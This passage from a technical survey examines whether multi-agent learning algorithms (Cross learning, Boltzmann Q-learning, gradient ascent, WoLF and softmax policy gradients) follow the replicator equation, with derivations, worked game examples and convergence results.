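The time this takes depends heavily on the step size $\alpha$. With payoffs of 0.75 and 0.25, the expected product falls by a fraction of about $0.625\alpha^2$ per round. At a step size of 0.001, it halves after 1.1 million rounds, or about 44 circuits near the centre. At 0.1, it halves after 110 rounds, which is less than half a circuit.

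The equation is reliable for much longer when it has an attractor, a set that draws in every solution starting close to it. Benaïm and Weibull show that a population near an attractor stays there for a time that grows exponentially with $N$, though it may eventually leave. If individuals never switch to an action that nobody uses, and may abandon any action that only some use, the population reaches a pure profile in finite time with probability one, even if the equation has a stable mixed rest point. Benaïm and Weibull call this metastability, and note that large populations may take too long to reach a pure profile for this to matter in practice.

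A more troubling case is when the algorithm ends in a state that the equation moves away from. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) studies Bush–Mosteller learners with a fixed aspiration of 2 in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 4 and cooperating against a defector 0. The mean-field equation has a stable rest point at which each player cooperates 37 per cent of the time, and it carries players away from mutual cooperation. But mutual cooperation pays both players more than their aspiration, so if they ever become certain to cooperate, they will keep cooperating.

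Near that corner, the expected change differs from what usually happens. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.99 and have a learning rate of 0.5. The expected probability of cooperating falls, because one successful defection changes the defector's policy by about one half. But both players will most likely cooperate, which makes a later defection less likely, and the chance that neither ever defects again is about 92 per cent. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the equation helps to explain the transient phase, especially at low learning rates, but can mislead about the long run. They also found that occasional mistakes in carrying out an action can change the dynamics dramatically. *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) had already shown that the mismatch between the equation and long-run behaviour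 is general for Bush and Mosteller's model.

### Large batches instead of small steps

Averaging many rounds before each update also removes the noise. The players hold their policies fixed for $K$ rounds, average the changes that the learning rule calls for, and apply the result once. This divides the noise variance of an update by $K$, so the typical deviation over a time span $T$ becomes $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha T/K}$. As $K$ grows, the process approaches

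$$x_{m+1} = x_m + \alpha f(x_m),$$

where $m$ counts updates. This limit is deterministic, but it still moves in jumps. In matching pennies it spirals outward even without noise, as discrete multiplicative weights also does. Doubling the batch and halving the step reduce the noise equally and cost the same number of rounds per unit of rescaled time, but only the smaller step also brings the jumps closer to the differential equation.

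Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, tested this route on a form of Q-learning. The algorithm keeps two sets of action values, one that it updates within a batch and one that governs its behaviour until the batch ends. Barfuss ran 100 policy updates with batches of 50, 500 and 5,000, in a two-state single-agent problem and a two-state, two-agent version of matching pennies. The learning paths approached the deterministic ones as the batch grew, but the number of interactions rose from 5,050 to 505,000.

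To save interactions, Barfuss then let agents fill their batches by replaying stored experiences. With 5,100 interactions and batches of 5,000, a version that replayed correlated experiences matched the deterministic path well in the single-agent problem. It did not match it well with two agents, which Barfuss attributes to the replay ignoring the other agent's actions. The averaging argument requires rewards generated by all the players' current policies, and stored rewards do not meet this requirement if the other player's policy has since changed.

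### A checklist

These checks separate ordinary noise from a wrong equation, and a short-run match from a long-run one.

1. **Overlay simulated runs on the vector field.** In a game with two players and two actions, arrows on a square can show the equation's direction at each pair of policies. Bloembergen and colleagues made such plots for their Cross learners and for other algorithms, each with its own equation. Paths can coincide even when the speeds differ, so it is worth marking equal times on both. With their step size of 0.001 and payoffs of 1 and 0, a circuit near the centre of matching pennies takes about 12,600 rounds and the expected product halves only after about 690,000, so a plot of a few circuits cannot reveal the drift to the edge. The numerical solution needs checking too, and a constant of motion offers an easy test. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of rock-paper-scissors,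 the product of the three probabilities changed by only 0.015 per cent over 50,000 integration steps.

2. **Halve the step size and compare at the same rescaled time.** This means running twice as many rounds. The scatter between runs should shrink by a factor of about 1.4, and the gap between their average and the equation's solution should roughly halve, provided the runs have not split between different outcomes. A gap that persists points to a wrong equation, as happens when a model assumes that Q-learning updates every action but the algorithm updates only the chosen one. Rare failures can fall much faster than the scatter. For a single Cross learner that starts at even odds between actions paying 0.6 and 0.5, a diffusion approximation puts the chance of ending on the worse action at about 4 per cent with a step size of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent with 0.05.

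3. **Vary the batch while keeping the step size fixed.** Four times the batch should halve the scatter. If the average path still differs from the differential equation once the scatter is small, the size of the jumps is a likely cause. Each batch should contain fresh play under the current policies.

4. **Look near the edges.** Some runs should start with action probabilities of 0.01 or less, and some should continue well past the point where the policies seem to have settled. If a Cross learner's other action always pays $r$, an action with probability $\delta$ has a chance of about $e^{-\delta/(\alpha r)}$ of never being taken again, so trouble begins when $\delta$ is close to $\alpha r$. Other algorithms become noisier there. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe a standard payoff estimate that divides the reward by the probability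 of the action taken. For a fixed reward, its standard deviation is about ten times as large at a probability of 0.01 as at one half. Designers can also keep the policy away from the edge altogether, as *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* does for learning automata, but this changes the algorithm and therefore requires a new equation.

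## Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration

Cross's rule adjusts the policy directly. A Q-learner instead estimates what each action is worth and derives its policy from the estimates. In a repeated matrix game it needs only one estimate per action, the Q-value $Q_i$. After taking action $i$ and receiving reward $r$, it makes the update

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \alpha\,(r - Q_i),$$

so $Q_i$ is a running average of the rewards from that action, with recent rewards counting most. Under Boltzmann exploration, the agent then chooses its next action by a softmax:

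$$x_i = \frac{e^{Q_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. If one of two actions has a value 1 higher than the other, the agent takes it 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 99.995 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1. Multiplying all the payoffs by 5 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 5, so a temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

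### From the values to the policy

The derivation by Tuyls and colleagues starts by differentiating the softmax. Taking logarithms gives $\ln x_i = Q_i/\tau - \ln\sum_j e^{Q_j/\tau}$, and the derivative is

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[\dot Q_i - \sum_j x_j \dot Q_j\Big].$$

Next comes the value update. Suppose for now that the agent updates every action's value in every round, using the expected reward $f_i$. If each round counts as $\alpha$ units of time, then $\dot Q_i = f_i - Q_i$ in the limit of small steps. Substituting this gives

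$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[f_i - \sum_j x_j f_j\Big] - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big[Q_i - \sum_j x_j Q_j\Big].$$

The Q-values are still in the second bracket, but the softmax can be inverted to remove them. It implies that $Q_i = \tau \ln x_i$ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and the constant cancels. With the payoffs of a two-player game inserted, the result is

$$\dot x_i = \frac{x_i}{\tau}\big[(Ay)_i - x^\top A y\big] \;-\; x_i\Big[\ln x_i - \sum_j x_j \ln x_j\Big].$$

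The first term is the replicator equation divided by the temperature. The second is the entropy term, which raises the probability of rare actions, lowers that of common ones, and is zero when all actions are equally likely. The comparison between this term and mutation is imperfect. Galstyan (2009) argues in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning* that the term has no direct analogue in population biology because it comes from the softmax.

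Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived equations of the same form from a related learning rule. Their agents add up past rewards but forget them at some rate, and the entropy term is proportional to that rate. With perfect memory, the term disappears and the plain replicator equation remains, even though the agents still choose by softmax. The tendency towards randomness therefore depends on forgetting as well as on random choice. If an agent never forgets, the differences between its actions' scores keep growing and eventually outweigh the effect of any fixed temperature.

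With two actions the equation is easiest to read in terms of the log-odds $u = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. If $g$ is the payoff gap, then

$$\dot u = \frac{g}{\tau} - u .$$

The log-odds always move towards $g/\tau$ and would settle there if the other player stopped learning, whereas under the replicator equation a constant gap keeps them moving in the same direction without limit.

Many papers multiply the whole equation by $\tau$. If all agents share one temperature, this changes only the unit of time. If their temperatures differ, it scales each agent's rate of change by that agent's own temperature, which leaves the rest points the same but can change the paths and basins of attraction.

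### Where the learners come to rest

Setting the rate of change to zero for policies that use every action gives

$$x_i = \frac{e^{(Ay)_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(Ay)_j/\tau}},$$

and the same condition for the other player. Economists call a pair of policies that satisfies both conditions a logit quantal response equilibrium. Each player responds to the other's actual behaviour, choosing better actions more often but not exclusively. As the temperature falls to zero, such equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and as it rises, they approach uniform randomness. The corners of the policy space are also rest points of the equation, but they are unstable at any positive temperature.

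*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that the equation is a replicator equation for a modified game, in which each player's payoff includes a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how random a policy is. A quantal response equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this modified game.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the gap is $-(1+y)$, so two agents with the same temperature settle where

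$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1+x)/\tau}} .$$

| Temperature | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff to each | Gain from switching to certain defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 2.10 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 23% | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.00005 |

At temperature 1 both agents earn more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but their Q-values show that they have not learned to cooperate. Each agent values cooperation at 0.68 and defection at 1.91, and it cooperates 23 per cent of the time only because the softmax gives that probability to an action valued 1.23 below the alternative. The agent cooperates 27 per cent of the time against a partner who always defects, but only 12 per cent against one who always cooperates, because defection then has a larger advantage. An agent disposed to return cooperation would cooperate more with the second partner.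 An experimenter who finds cooperation among Q-learners should therefore check whether it persists at a lower temperature. Agents that remember past play can have other reasons to cooperate, but these agents store only their two Q-values.

The last column of the table measures how far each policy is from a best response. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give a general formula for it: no player can gain more than

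$$\varepsilon = \max_k \tau_k\Big[\max_i \ln x_{ki} - \sum_i x_{ki}\ln x_{ki}\Big]$$

by deviating, where $k$ runs over the players. With two actions the bracket never exceeds about 0.28, so the temperature alone gives a quick bound.

### Updating only the chosen action

The derivation assumed that the agent updates every value in every round. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the action it took, so $Q_i$ changes with probability $x_i$ and the expected motion is

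$$\dot Q_i = x_i\,(f_i - Q_i).$$

The values of rare actions now adjust slowly. Rest points at which every action is used are unchanged, since they still require $Q_i = f_i$, but the Q-values can no longer be eliminated from the equation. Two agents with the same policy can move in different directions if their Q-values differ by a constant, so no equation in the policies alone can describe the dynamics.

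The error can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose an agent at temperature 1 has values of 2.2 and 0 for two actions that now pay 3 and 4. It takes the first action 90 per cent of the time. If it updated both values, the first value minus the second would change at a rate of $0.8 - 4 = -3.2$, and the agent would become more likely to take the better action. Updating only the chosen action gives an average rate of $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 4 = +0.32$, so the worse action at first becomes more likely.

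Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls introduced in 2010, divides the step by the probability of the action taken:

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + \frac{\alpha}{x_i}\,(r - Q_i).$$

The agent makes this update with probability $x_i$, so the two factors cancel and every value moves at the expected rate $\alpha(f_i - Q_i)$. Bloembergen and colleagues report that this version follows the equation of Tuyls and colleagues. Some versions also add the discounted value of the best action to each reward, but this adds the same amount to every value and so cancels in the softmax.

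When $x_i$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the repaired update overshoots the reward it should move towards, because the fraction $\alpha/x_i$ exceeds 1. At temperature 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation has a probability of about 0.000045, so even a step size of 0.001 would make the fraction more than 20. Implementations therefore need to cap the fraction, and when $x_i$ is small enough for the cap to apply, the algorithm departs from the equation again.

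*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives the same equation for agents that hold their policies fixed for a while, average the rewards of each action and then update all the values together. Updating in batches avoids dividing by small probabilities, but each batch must be long enough to include the rare actions.

Low temperatures also amplify noise. An update that changes $Q_i$ by $\alpha(r-Q_i)$ changes the log-odds by $\alpha(r-Q_i)/\tau$, so the effective step size is $\alpha/\tau$. Galstyan found in simulations that agents with lower temperatures generally needed a smaller learning rate to reproduce the predicted behaviour. The step-size test from the previous section should therefore halve $\alpha$ at a fixed temperature, and start with a smaller $\alpha$ when the temperature is low.

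### Convergence in two-by-two games

Kianercy and Galstyan proved that the equation always converges to a rest point in games with two players and two actions each, as long as both explore at a fixed positive temperature. In log-odds the system is

$$\dot u = \frac{g(y)}{\tau_1} - u, \qquad \dot v = \frac{h(x)}{\tau_2} - v,$$

where $v$ and $h$ are the second player's log-odds and payoff gap. The terms $-u$ and $-v$ make any region of the plane shrink as its points move, its area falling like $e^{-2t}$. If there were a closed loop, the points inside it would have to stay inside and keep filling the same area, which contradicts the shrinking. Because the payoff gaps are bounded, the log-odds cannot run off to infinity either, and in a plane that leaves only convergence to a rest point.

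*FAQ-Learning in Matrix Games* (Kaisers and Tuyls, 2011) gives an independent proof based on the stability of each rest point under small disturbances. Both proofs show that the learners end up near a Nash equilibrium if the temperature gradually decreases. The proofs concern the mean-field equation, so they apply to an actual learner only if it takes small steps and uses the frequency adjustment or an equivalent.

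In matching pennies, exploration turns the closed loops of the replicator equation into inward spirals around the same equilibrium, because the entropy term vanishes at even odds. Near the equilibrium, each circuit multiplies the distance from it by $e^{-4\pi\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. This factor is about 28 per cent at temperature 0.1 but 88 per cent at 0.01, so a short run at low temperature can look like a permanent cycle. Kianercy and Galstyan believe that an earlier analysis by Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel mistook a slow spiral for such a cycle.

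The guarantee applies only to Boltzmann exploration. Wunder, Littman and Babes found that Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma may never settle from some starting points under ε-greedy exploration, where the agent chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes its highest-valued action. The argument also does not extend to larger games, because a shrinking volume in more than two dimensions can still contain cycles or chaos, as Sato and Crutchfield found in rock-paper-scissors.

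### Temperature as a control

Changing the temperature moves the rest points and can also create or destroy them. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1, 3 and 3, they satisfy

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{3x-2}{\tau}$$

for two agents with the same temperature. At temperature 0.3 there are three solutions, with the agents hunting stag about 94, 82 and 0.1 per cent of the time. The middle one is unstable and separates the two basins for agents with identical starting policies. Without exploration that boundary is at 67 per cent, so exploration has already made the stag outcome harder to reach. At a temperature of about 0.32 the upper two solutions meet and disappear, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. Above it, the agents end up hunting hare from every starting point.

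This means that a temporary rise in temperature can have a permanent effect. Suppose two agents hunt stag almost all the time at temperature 0.1. With a step size of 0.001, raising the temperature to 0.5 for 2,800 rounds lowers the value of stag relative to hare so much that the agents settle on hare when the temperature returns to 0.1. One agent can cause the same shift by raising only its own temperature, but it must raise it further, to about 1.44 if its partner hardly explores.

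Only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives high exploration. In a symmetric two-action game, this is the equilibrium where both agents play the action with the higher payoff against a partner who picks at random. Here hare yields 3 against such a partner and stag yields 2.5. Kianercy and Galstyan use a stag hunt with payoffs of 6, 0, 3 and 2, in which stag is the better choice against a random partner, so raising the temperature there would lead the agents to hunt stag.

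Leonardos and Piliouras build a general theory of this effect. When two players in a two-action coordination game agree on which equilibrium is better, enough exploration by either of them moves both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whatever the other's exploration schedule. When they prefer different equilibria, as in the battle of the sexes, the outcome depends on when and how much each explores. They also prove that exploration can multiply or divide the players' eventual payoffs by any factor. A variant of the stag hunt shows how the loss can be arbitrarily large. If the payoff is $M$ for hunting stag together, $-M$ for hunting it alone and always 1 for hunting hare, then hare is risk-dominant for every $M$ above 1, and a period of exploration can reduce payoffs from $M$ to 1.

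In one of their simulations, the two players had ten actions each, and both gained by raising the same randomly generated quantity. Runs started near each pair of actions settled at different local optima. Raising the temperature brought every run to nearly uniform play, and lowering it again took every run to the global optimum. A schedule that moves learners away from poor outcomes in one game can move them away from a good outcome in another, so designers should check risk dominance before choosing a schedule.

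Unequal temperatures can produce stable outcomes that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. Suppose action 1's payoff advantage over action 2 is $y + 0.1$ for the first player and $x - 0.8$ for the second, where $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that the first and second players choose action 1. The first player always prefers action 1, and the second prefers it only if the first chooses it more than 80 per cent of the time, so the only Nash equilibrium has both choosing action 1. If the second player hardly explores, Kianercy and Galstyan's analysis gives two stable rest points whenever the first player's temperature is between about 0.07 and 0.79. At a temperature of 0.3, one is close to the Nash equilibrium. At the other, the first player explores so much that it chooses action 1 only 58 per cent of the time, so the second sticks to action 2.

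### How much exploration guarantees convergence

With more players or actions, convergence at low temperatures is no longer certain, but enough exploration restores it. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that in any game with $N$ players the equation converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium if every player's temperature satisfies

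$$\tau_k > \delta\,(N-1).$$

The influence bound $\delta$ is the most that one player can change the reward of any other player's action by switching its own action. The entropy bonus makes each player's modified payoff concave in its own policy, and above the threshold this concavity outweighs the influence of the other players.

The condition is sufficient but often far from necessary. In the stag hunt $\delta$ is 3, so the theorem requires a temperature above 3, although the second stable outcome disappears at 0.32. In the prisoner's dilemma it requires a temperature above 4, although the equation converges at any positive temperature. Temperatures high enough to meet the condition can also defeat the purpose of learning, because agents then choose almost at random. At temperature 3, the stag hunters choose stag 44 per cent of the time. The same paper proves that, under a condition on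 long-run averages, learners who never settle can earn more in total than they would at the equilibrium.

The factor $N-1$ assumes that everyone affects everyone else. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues replaced it with properties of a network in which each agent plays a two-player game with each neighbour, uses one policy for all of them and adds up the payoffs. One of their conditions is

$$\tau_k > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,d_{\max},$$

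where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has. The factor $\sigma$ is the largest spectral norm of $A+B$ over all the links, which measures how far the two players' interests coincide. In a ring every agent has two neighbours, so the threshold is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. If all links carry the same game, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix can replace $d_{\max}$. For a star with one hub and 100 other agents, that lowers the factor from 100 to 10.

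Subtracting a constant from all of a player's payoffs against a given opponent action changes $\sigma$ but not the learning equation, so it can often tighten the bound. In the two-player stag hunt, centring the payoffs against each opponent action on zero lowers the threshold from about 5.6 to about 1.5.

When every link is zero-sum, $\sigma$ is zero and any positive temperature is enough. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) had already shown that competitive networks have a unique quantal response equilibrium when every agent explores. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) notes that this equilibrium is unique at positive temperature even when the underlying game has several Nash equilibria, and uses it to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium.

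In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to random networks of $N$ agents, in which each pair is linked with probability $p$. The main part of their temperature threshold is the expected number of neighbours, $p(N-1)$. If $p$ falls as $N$ grows so that this number stays fixed, the rest of the threshold grows no faster than the logarithm of $N$. Their main theorems omit a factor for the size of the payoffs, but the lemma behind them includes one. The factor is needed because multiplying every payoff by ten must raise the required temperature tenfold.

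Their simulations used a network version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal rewards for ties, for which that factor is 0.2. With 150 agents and $p = 0.05$, the bound guarantees convergence with 95 per cent probability at temperatures above about 4.9. In practice, the lowest temperature at which all 50 simulations converged stayed below 2 even with more than 150 agents. At $p = 0.75$, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. The simulated agents updated every action's value using its expected payoff, so the results leave out sampling noise and the bias from updating only the chosen action.

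## Gradient ascent and policy gradients

Unlike Cross learners and Q-learners, gradient methods calculate or estimate how the expected payoff depends on the policy. They then move the policy in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. Much of deep reinforcement learning works this way, so it would be convenient if gradient methods also followed the replicator equation. Whether they do depends on whether the algorithm adjusts the probabilities directly or adjusts the scores from which it computes them.

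### Infinitesimal gradient ascent

In a two-action game, let $f_1(y)$ and $f_2(y)$ be the first player's expected payoffs from its two actions when the second player's policy is $y$. The first player's expected payoff is

$$V(x,y) = x\,f_1(y) + (1-x)\,f_2(y),$$

and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $f_1 - f_2$, which is the payoff gap $g$. A player who adds $\alpha g$ to $x$ in each round therefore follows, in the limit of small steps,

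$$\dot x = g(y), \qquad \dot y = h(x),$$

where $h$ is the second player's gap. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, analysed this system under the name infinitesimal gradient ascent. They assumed that both players know the payoff tables and can see each other's latest policy, which is far more information than a Cross learner has.

Gradient ascent lacks the factor $x(1-x)$ that slows the replicator equation near certainty. It therefore needs a separate rule to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, which holds a player at 0 or 1 for as long as the payoff gap would push the probability out of that range. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma both start by cooperating 99 per cent of the time, they reach certain defection after 0.69 units of time under gradient ascent. Under the replicator equation, their probability of cooperating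 takes 2.5 units just to fall to one half, and it never reaches zero.

Singh and colleagues proved that if both players follow this rule, either their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium or their average payoffs converge to those of one. The proof relies on each gap being linear in the other player's policy. The first player's gap has slope $u = a_{11} - a_{12} - a_{21} + a_{22}$, and the second player's has slope $u'$. If either slope is zero, that player's gap is constant, so that player moves to a pure action, and then the other player does too. If $uu'$ is positive, as in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, the policies also converge to an equilibrium. The policies can keep changing forever only if $uu'$ is negative, because one player then wants to match the other while the other wants to avoid being matched.

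Matching pennies is such a game. The equations are $\dot x = 2y-1$ and $\dot y = 1-2x$, and the squared distance from the centre, $(x-\tfrac12)^2 + (y-\tfrac12)^2$, stays constant, so the strategies move in circles. Each circuit takes $\pi$ units of time, a quarter of the period under the replicator equation near the centre. If both players start by playing heads with certainty, the second moves towards tails while the first keeps playing heads, until the pair joins the largest circle that fits inside the square. Over a full circle, $x$ and $y$ each average one half and their product averages one quarter, so the average payoff equals the equilibrium payoff of one half.

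This is a weak form of convergence. On the largest circle, the first player's expected payoff keeps swinging between 0.25 and 0.75.

Singh and colleagues sketch a proof that the theorem still holds for shrinking step sizes, such as $k^{-2/3}$ in round $k$. With a constant step size, the circles become outward spirals. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.01, each circuit increases the distance from the centre by about 6.5 per cent. In *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) studied a version in which each player adds up past payoffs before projecting the total onto the valid policies. They proved that in two-action zero-sum games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, at least one player is always at a pure action after finitely many rounds, unless play starts exactly at the equilibrium. The players' average policies still converge to the exact equilibrium.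 Gradient methods in general have no comparable guarantee in larger games, and *Agentic Markets*, a 2025 survey of gradient and no-regret learning, lists cycles and chaos among the possible outcomes.

### One gradient, several speeds

*A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls, 2012) compares gradient ascent with algorithms that learn only from rewards. In two-action games, their learning equations all contain the payoff gap between the two actions and differ mainly in what multiplies it. The table omits the overall step size, and its last column shows how each equation behaves in matching pennies.

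| Algorithm | Rate of change of $x$ | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal gradient ascent | $g$ | circles |
| Cross learning | $x(1-x)\,g$ | closed loops |
| Win or Learn Fast (WoLF) | $g$ times a small rate when winning, a large one when losing | converges |
| Weighted policy learner | $(1-x)\,g$ if $g>0$, $x\,g$ if $g<0$ | converges |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | $x(1-x)\,[\,g/\tau - \ln\frac{x}{1-x}\,]$ | converges |

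With more than two actions, gradient ascent changes the probability of action $i$ at the rate $f_i - \frac1n\sum_j f_j$, as long as no probability is 0 or 1. The replicator equation weights the average by the actions' probabilities and multiplies the whole difference by the probability of action $i$. Kaisers and colleagues therefore describe Cross learning as gradient ascent with proportional updates. The weights reflect how often the agent takes each action. Bloembergen and colleagues point out that plain gradient ascent behaves as if the agent sampled all its actions equally often, whereas an agent that learns from its own rewards gets more information about the actions it takes more often.

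Multiplying the gap by a factor that depends only on the player's own probability cannot make matching pennies converge. If the factor is $w(x)$ for the first player and $w(y)$ for the second, then

$$\int \frac{x-\frac12}{w(x)}\,dx + \int \frac{y-\frac12}{w(y)}\,dy$$

is constant along every path, as differentiating it confirms. With $w=1$ this gives the circles of gradient ascent, and with $w=x(1-x)$ it gives the loops of Cross learning. To spiral inwards, a player must move towards its equilibrium policy faster than away from it.

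Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, introduced WoLF, which uses two learning rates so that a player learns slowly when winning and quickly when losing. A player is winning if its current policy earns more than its equilibrium policy $x^*$ would earn against the same opponent. The difference in payoff is $(x-x^*)\,g$, which is positive exactly when the player is moving away from $x^*$. In matching pennies, each circuit therefore multiplies the distance from the centre by the square of the ratio of the small rate to the large one. If the large rate is twice the small one, the distance falls to a quarter with each circuit. Bowling and Veloso proved that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games.

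However, players must know an equilibrium to tell whether they are winning. One practical version uses the player's average past policy instead, but Abdallah and Lesser (2008), in *A Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Non-linear Dynamics*, report that it fails in another two-action game with a single mixed equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso's follow-up article, *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (2002), reports positive experimental results for WoLF in various games with several states.

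Abdallah and Lesser proposed the weighted policy learner to avoid the need for a reference policy. The player slows down as it approaches certainty but not as it retreats from it. At $x = 0.9$, the gap counts for a tenth of its size if it pushes the player further up and nine tenths if it pushes the player back. Abdallah and Lesser could not prove convergence in general, because the equations are nonlinear and they found no closed-form solution, so they solved them numerically. For matching pennies a short calculation is enough. With $X = x-\tfrac12$ and $Y = y-\tfrac12$,

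$$\frac{d}{dt}(X^2+Y^2) = -4\,|XY|\,(|X|+|Y|),$$

which is negative except when one of the players is momentarily at one half. Convergence is slow near the centre, however, because the two weights become almost equal there. Starting 0.3 away, the players are still 0.115 away after one circuit and 0.018 away after ten. In experiments the algorithm also converged in Shapley's game, a three-action game that had defeated the WoLF variants.

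### The softmax policy gradient

A neural network usually outputs a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into a policy, which gives the probability of each action. Policy-gradient methods change the network's parameters to raise the expected payoff. Some methods for training language models, such as group-relative policy optimisation, build on the same gradient.

The simplest case has no network, only one adjustable logit $\ell_i$ per action. Changing one logit changes every probability, and differentiating the softmax gives

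$$\frac{\partial x_j}{\partial \ell_i} = x_j\,(\mathbf 1_{i=j} - x_i),$$

where $\mathbf 1_{i=j}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected payoff $\sum_j x_j f_j$ is therefore

$$\dot \ell_i = x_i\Big[f_i - \sum_j x_j f_j\Big] = x_i A_i .$$

The bracket is the advantage $A_i$, the action's expected payoff minus that of the whole policy. Passing the moving logits back through the softmax gives the motion of the policy:

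$$\dot x_i = x_i\Big[\dot\ell_i - \sum_j x_j\dot\ell_j\Big] = x_i\Big[x_i A_i - \sum_j x_j^2 A_j\Big].$$

The softmax has now entered twice, once in the gradient and once on the way back to the policy. With two actions the advantages are $(1-x)g$ and $-xg$, so the difference between the logits changes at the rate $2x(1-x)g$ and

$$\dot x = 2x^2(1-x)^2\,g .$$

This is half the replicator speed at $x = 0.5$, but about fifty times slower at $x = 0.01$. The factor of 2 comes from having a separate logit for each action. If a single logit set the probability of the first action, the speed would halve.

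The next table shows the effects of the different speeds. Its third column gives the time an action takes to rise from 1 to 50 per cent probability when its payoff exceeds the other action's by 1. The last column covers the stag hunt when one player starts with a 90 per cent probability of hunting stag, and gives the starting probability the other player must exceed for both to end up hunting stag.

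| Rule | Speed | Time from 1% to 50% | Threshold for stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on probabilities | $g$ | 0.49 | 43% |
| Replicator equation | $x(1-x)g$ | 4.6 | 35% |
| Softmax policy gradient | $2x^2(1-x)^2g$ | 54 | 26% |

If the learner starts at 0.1 per cent instead, the replicator equation takes 6.9 units of time and the softmax gradient about 506. Under the softmax gradient, a learner that has nearly abandoned an action can therefore take very long to return to it. But this slowness can also help, because a player who is already likely to hunt stag keeps doing so for longer while the other catches up. If the players start at 90 and 30 per cent, the replicator equation leads to hare and the softmax gradient to stag. Substituting the replicator equation for the policy gradient can therefore give the wrong outcome as well as the wrong speed.

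In matching pennies, the softmax gradient still cycles because each player's probability changes at a rate equal to the payoff gap times a function of that player's own probability. The conserved quantity is now $\frac{1}{x(1-x)} + \frac{1}{y(1-y)}$.

### Measuring distance between policies

Gradient ascent moves in the direction that increases payoff most per unit of distance, so the direction depends on how we measure distance. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, changing an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is as large a move as changing it from 0.01 to 0.02. The Fisher metric instead measures how easily an observer could tell two policies apart from their actions. Detecting a small change of a given size takes about 25 times as many observations at a probability of 0.50 as at 0.01, so the change near 0.01 is much larger under this metric.

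For small changes $dx_i$, the squared Fisher distance is $\sum_i dx_i^2/x_i$. To find the steepest direction, we maximise the gain minus a penalty for distance,

$$\sum_i f_i\,dx_i - \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\sum_i \frac{dx_i^2}{x_i},$$

while keeping the sum of the changes at zero. Here $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. The solution is $dx_i = \varepsilon\,x_i\,[\,f_i - \sum_j x_j f_j\,]$, which is the replicator equation. With ordinary distance the same calculation gives plain gradient ascent. Biologists call this way of measuring distance the Shahshahani metric. Each player climbs only its own payoff, treating the other's policy as fixed, so the geometry does not stop the players from going round in circles.

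The natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in the early 2000s, applies the same idea to a policy's parameters. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how much a change in each parameter changes the policy. For separate logits, the matrix has entries $x_i(\mathbf 1_{i=j} - x_j)$. Multiplying it by the list of advantages gives $x_iA_i$, the ordinary gradient, so the natural gradient is the advantage itself:

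$$\dot\ell_i = A_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \dot x_i = x_i A_i .$$

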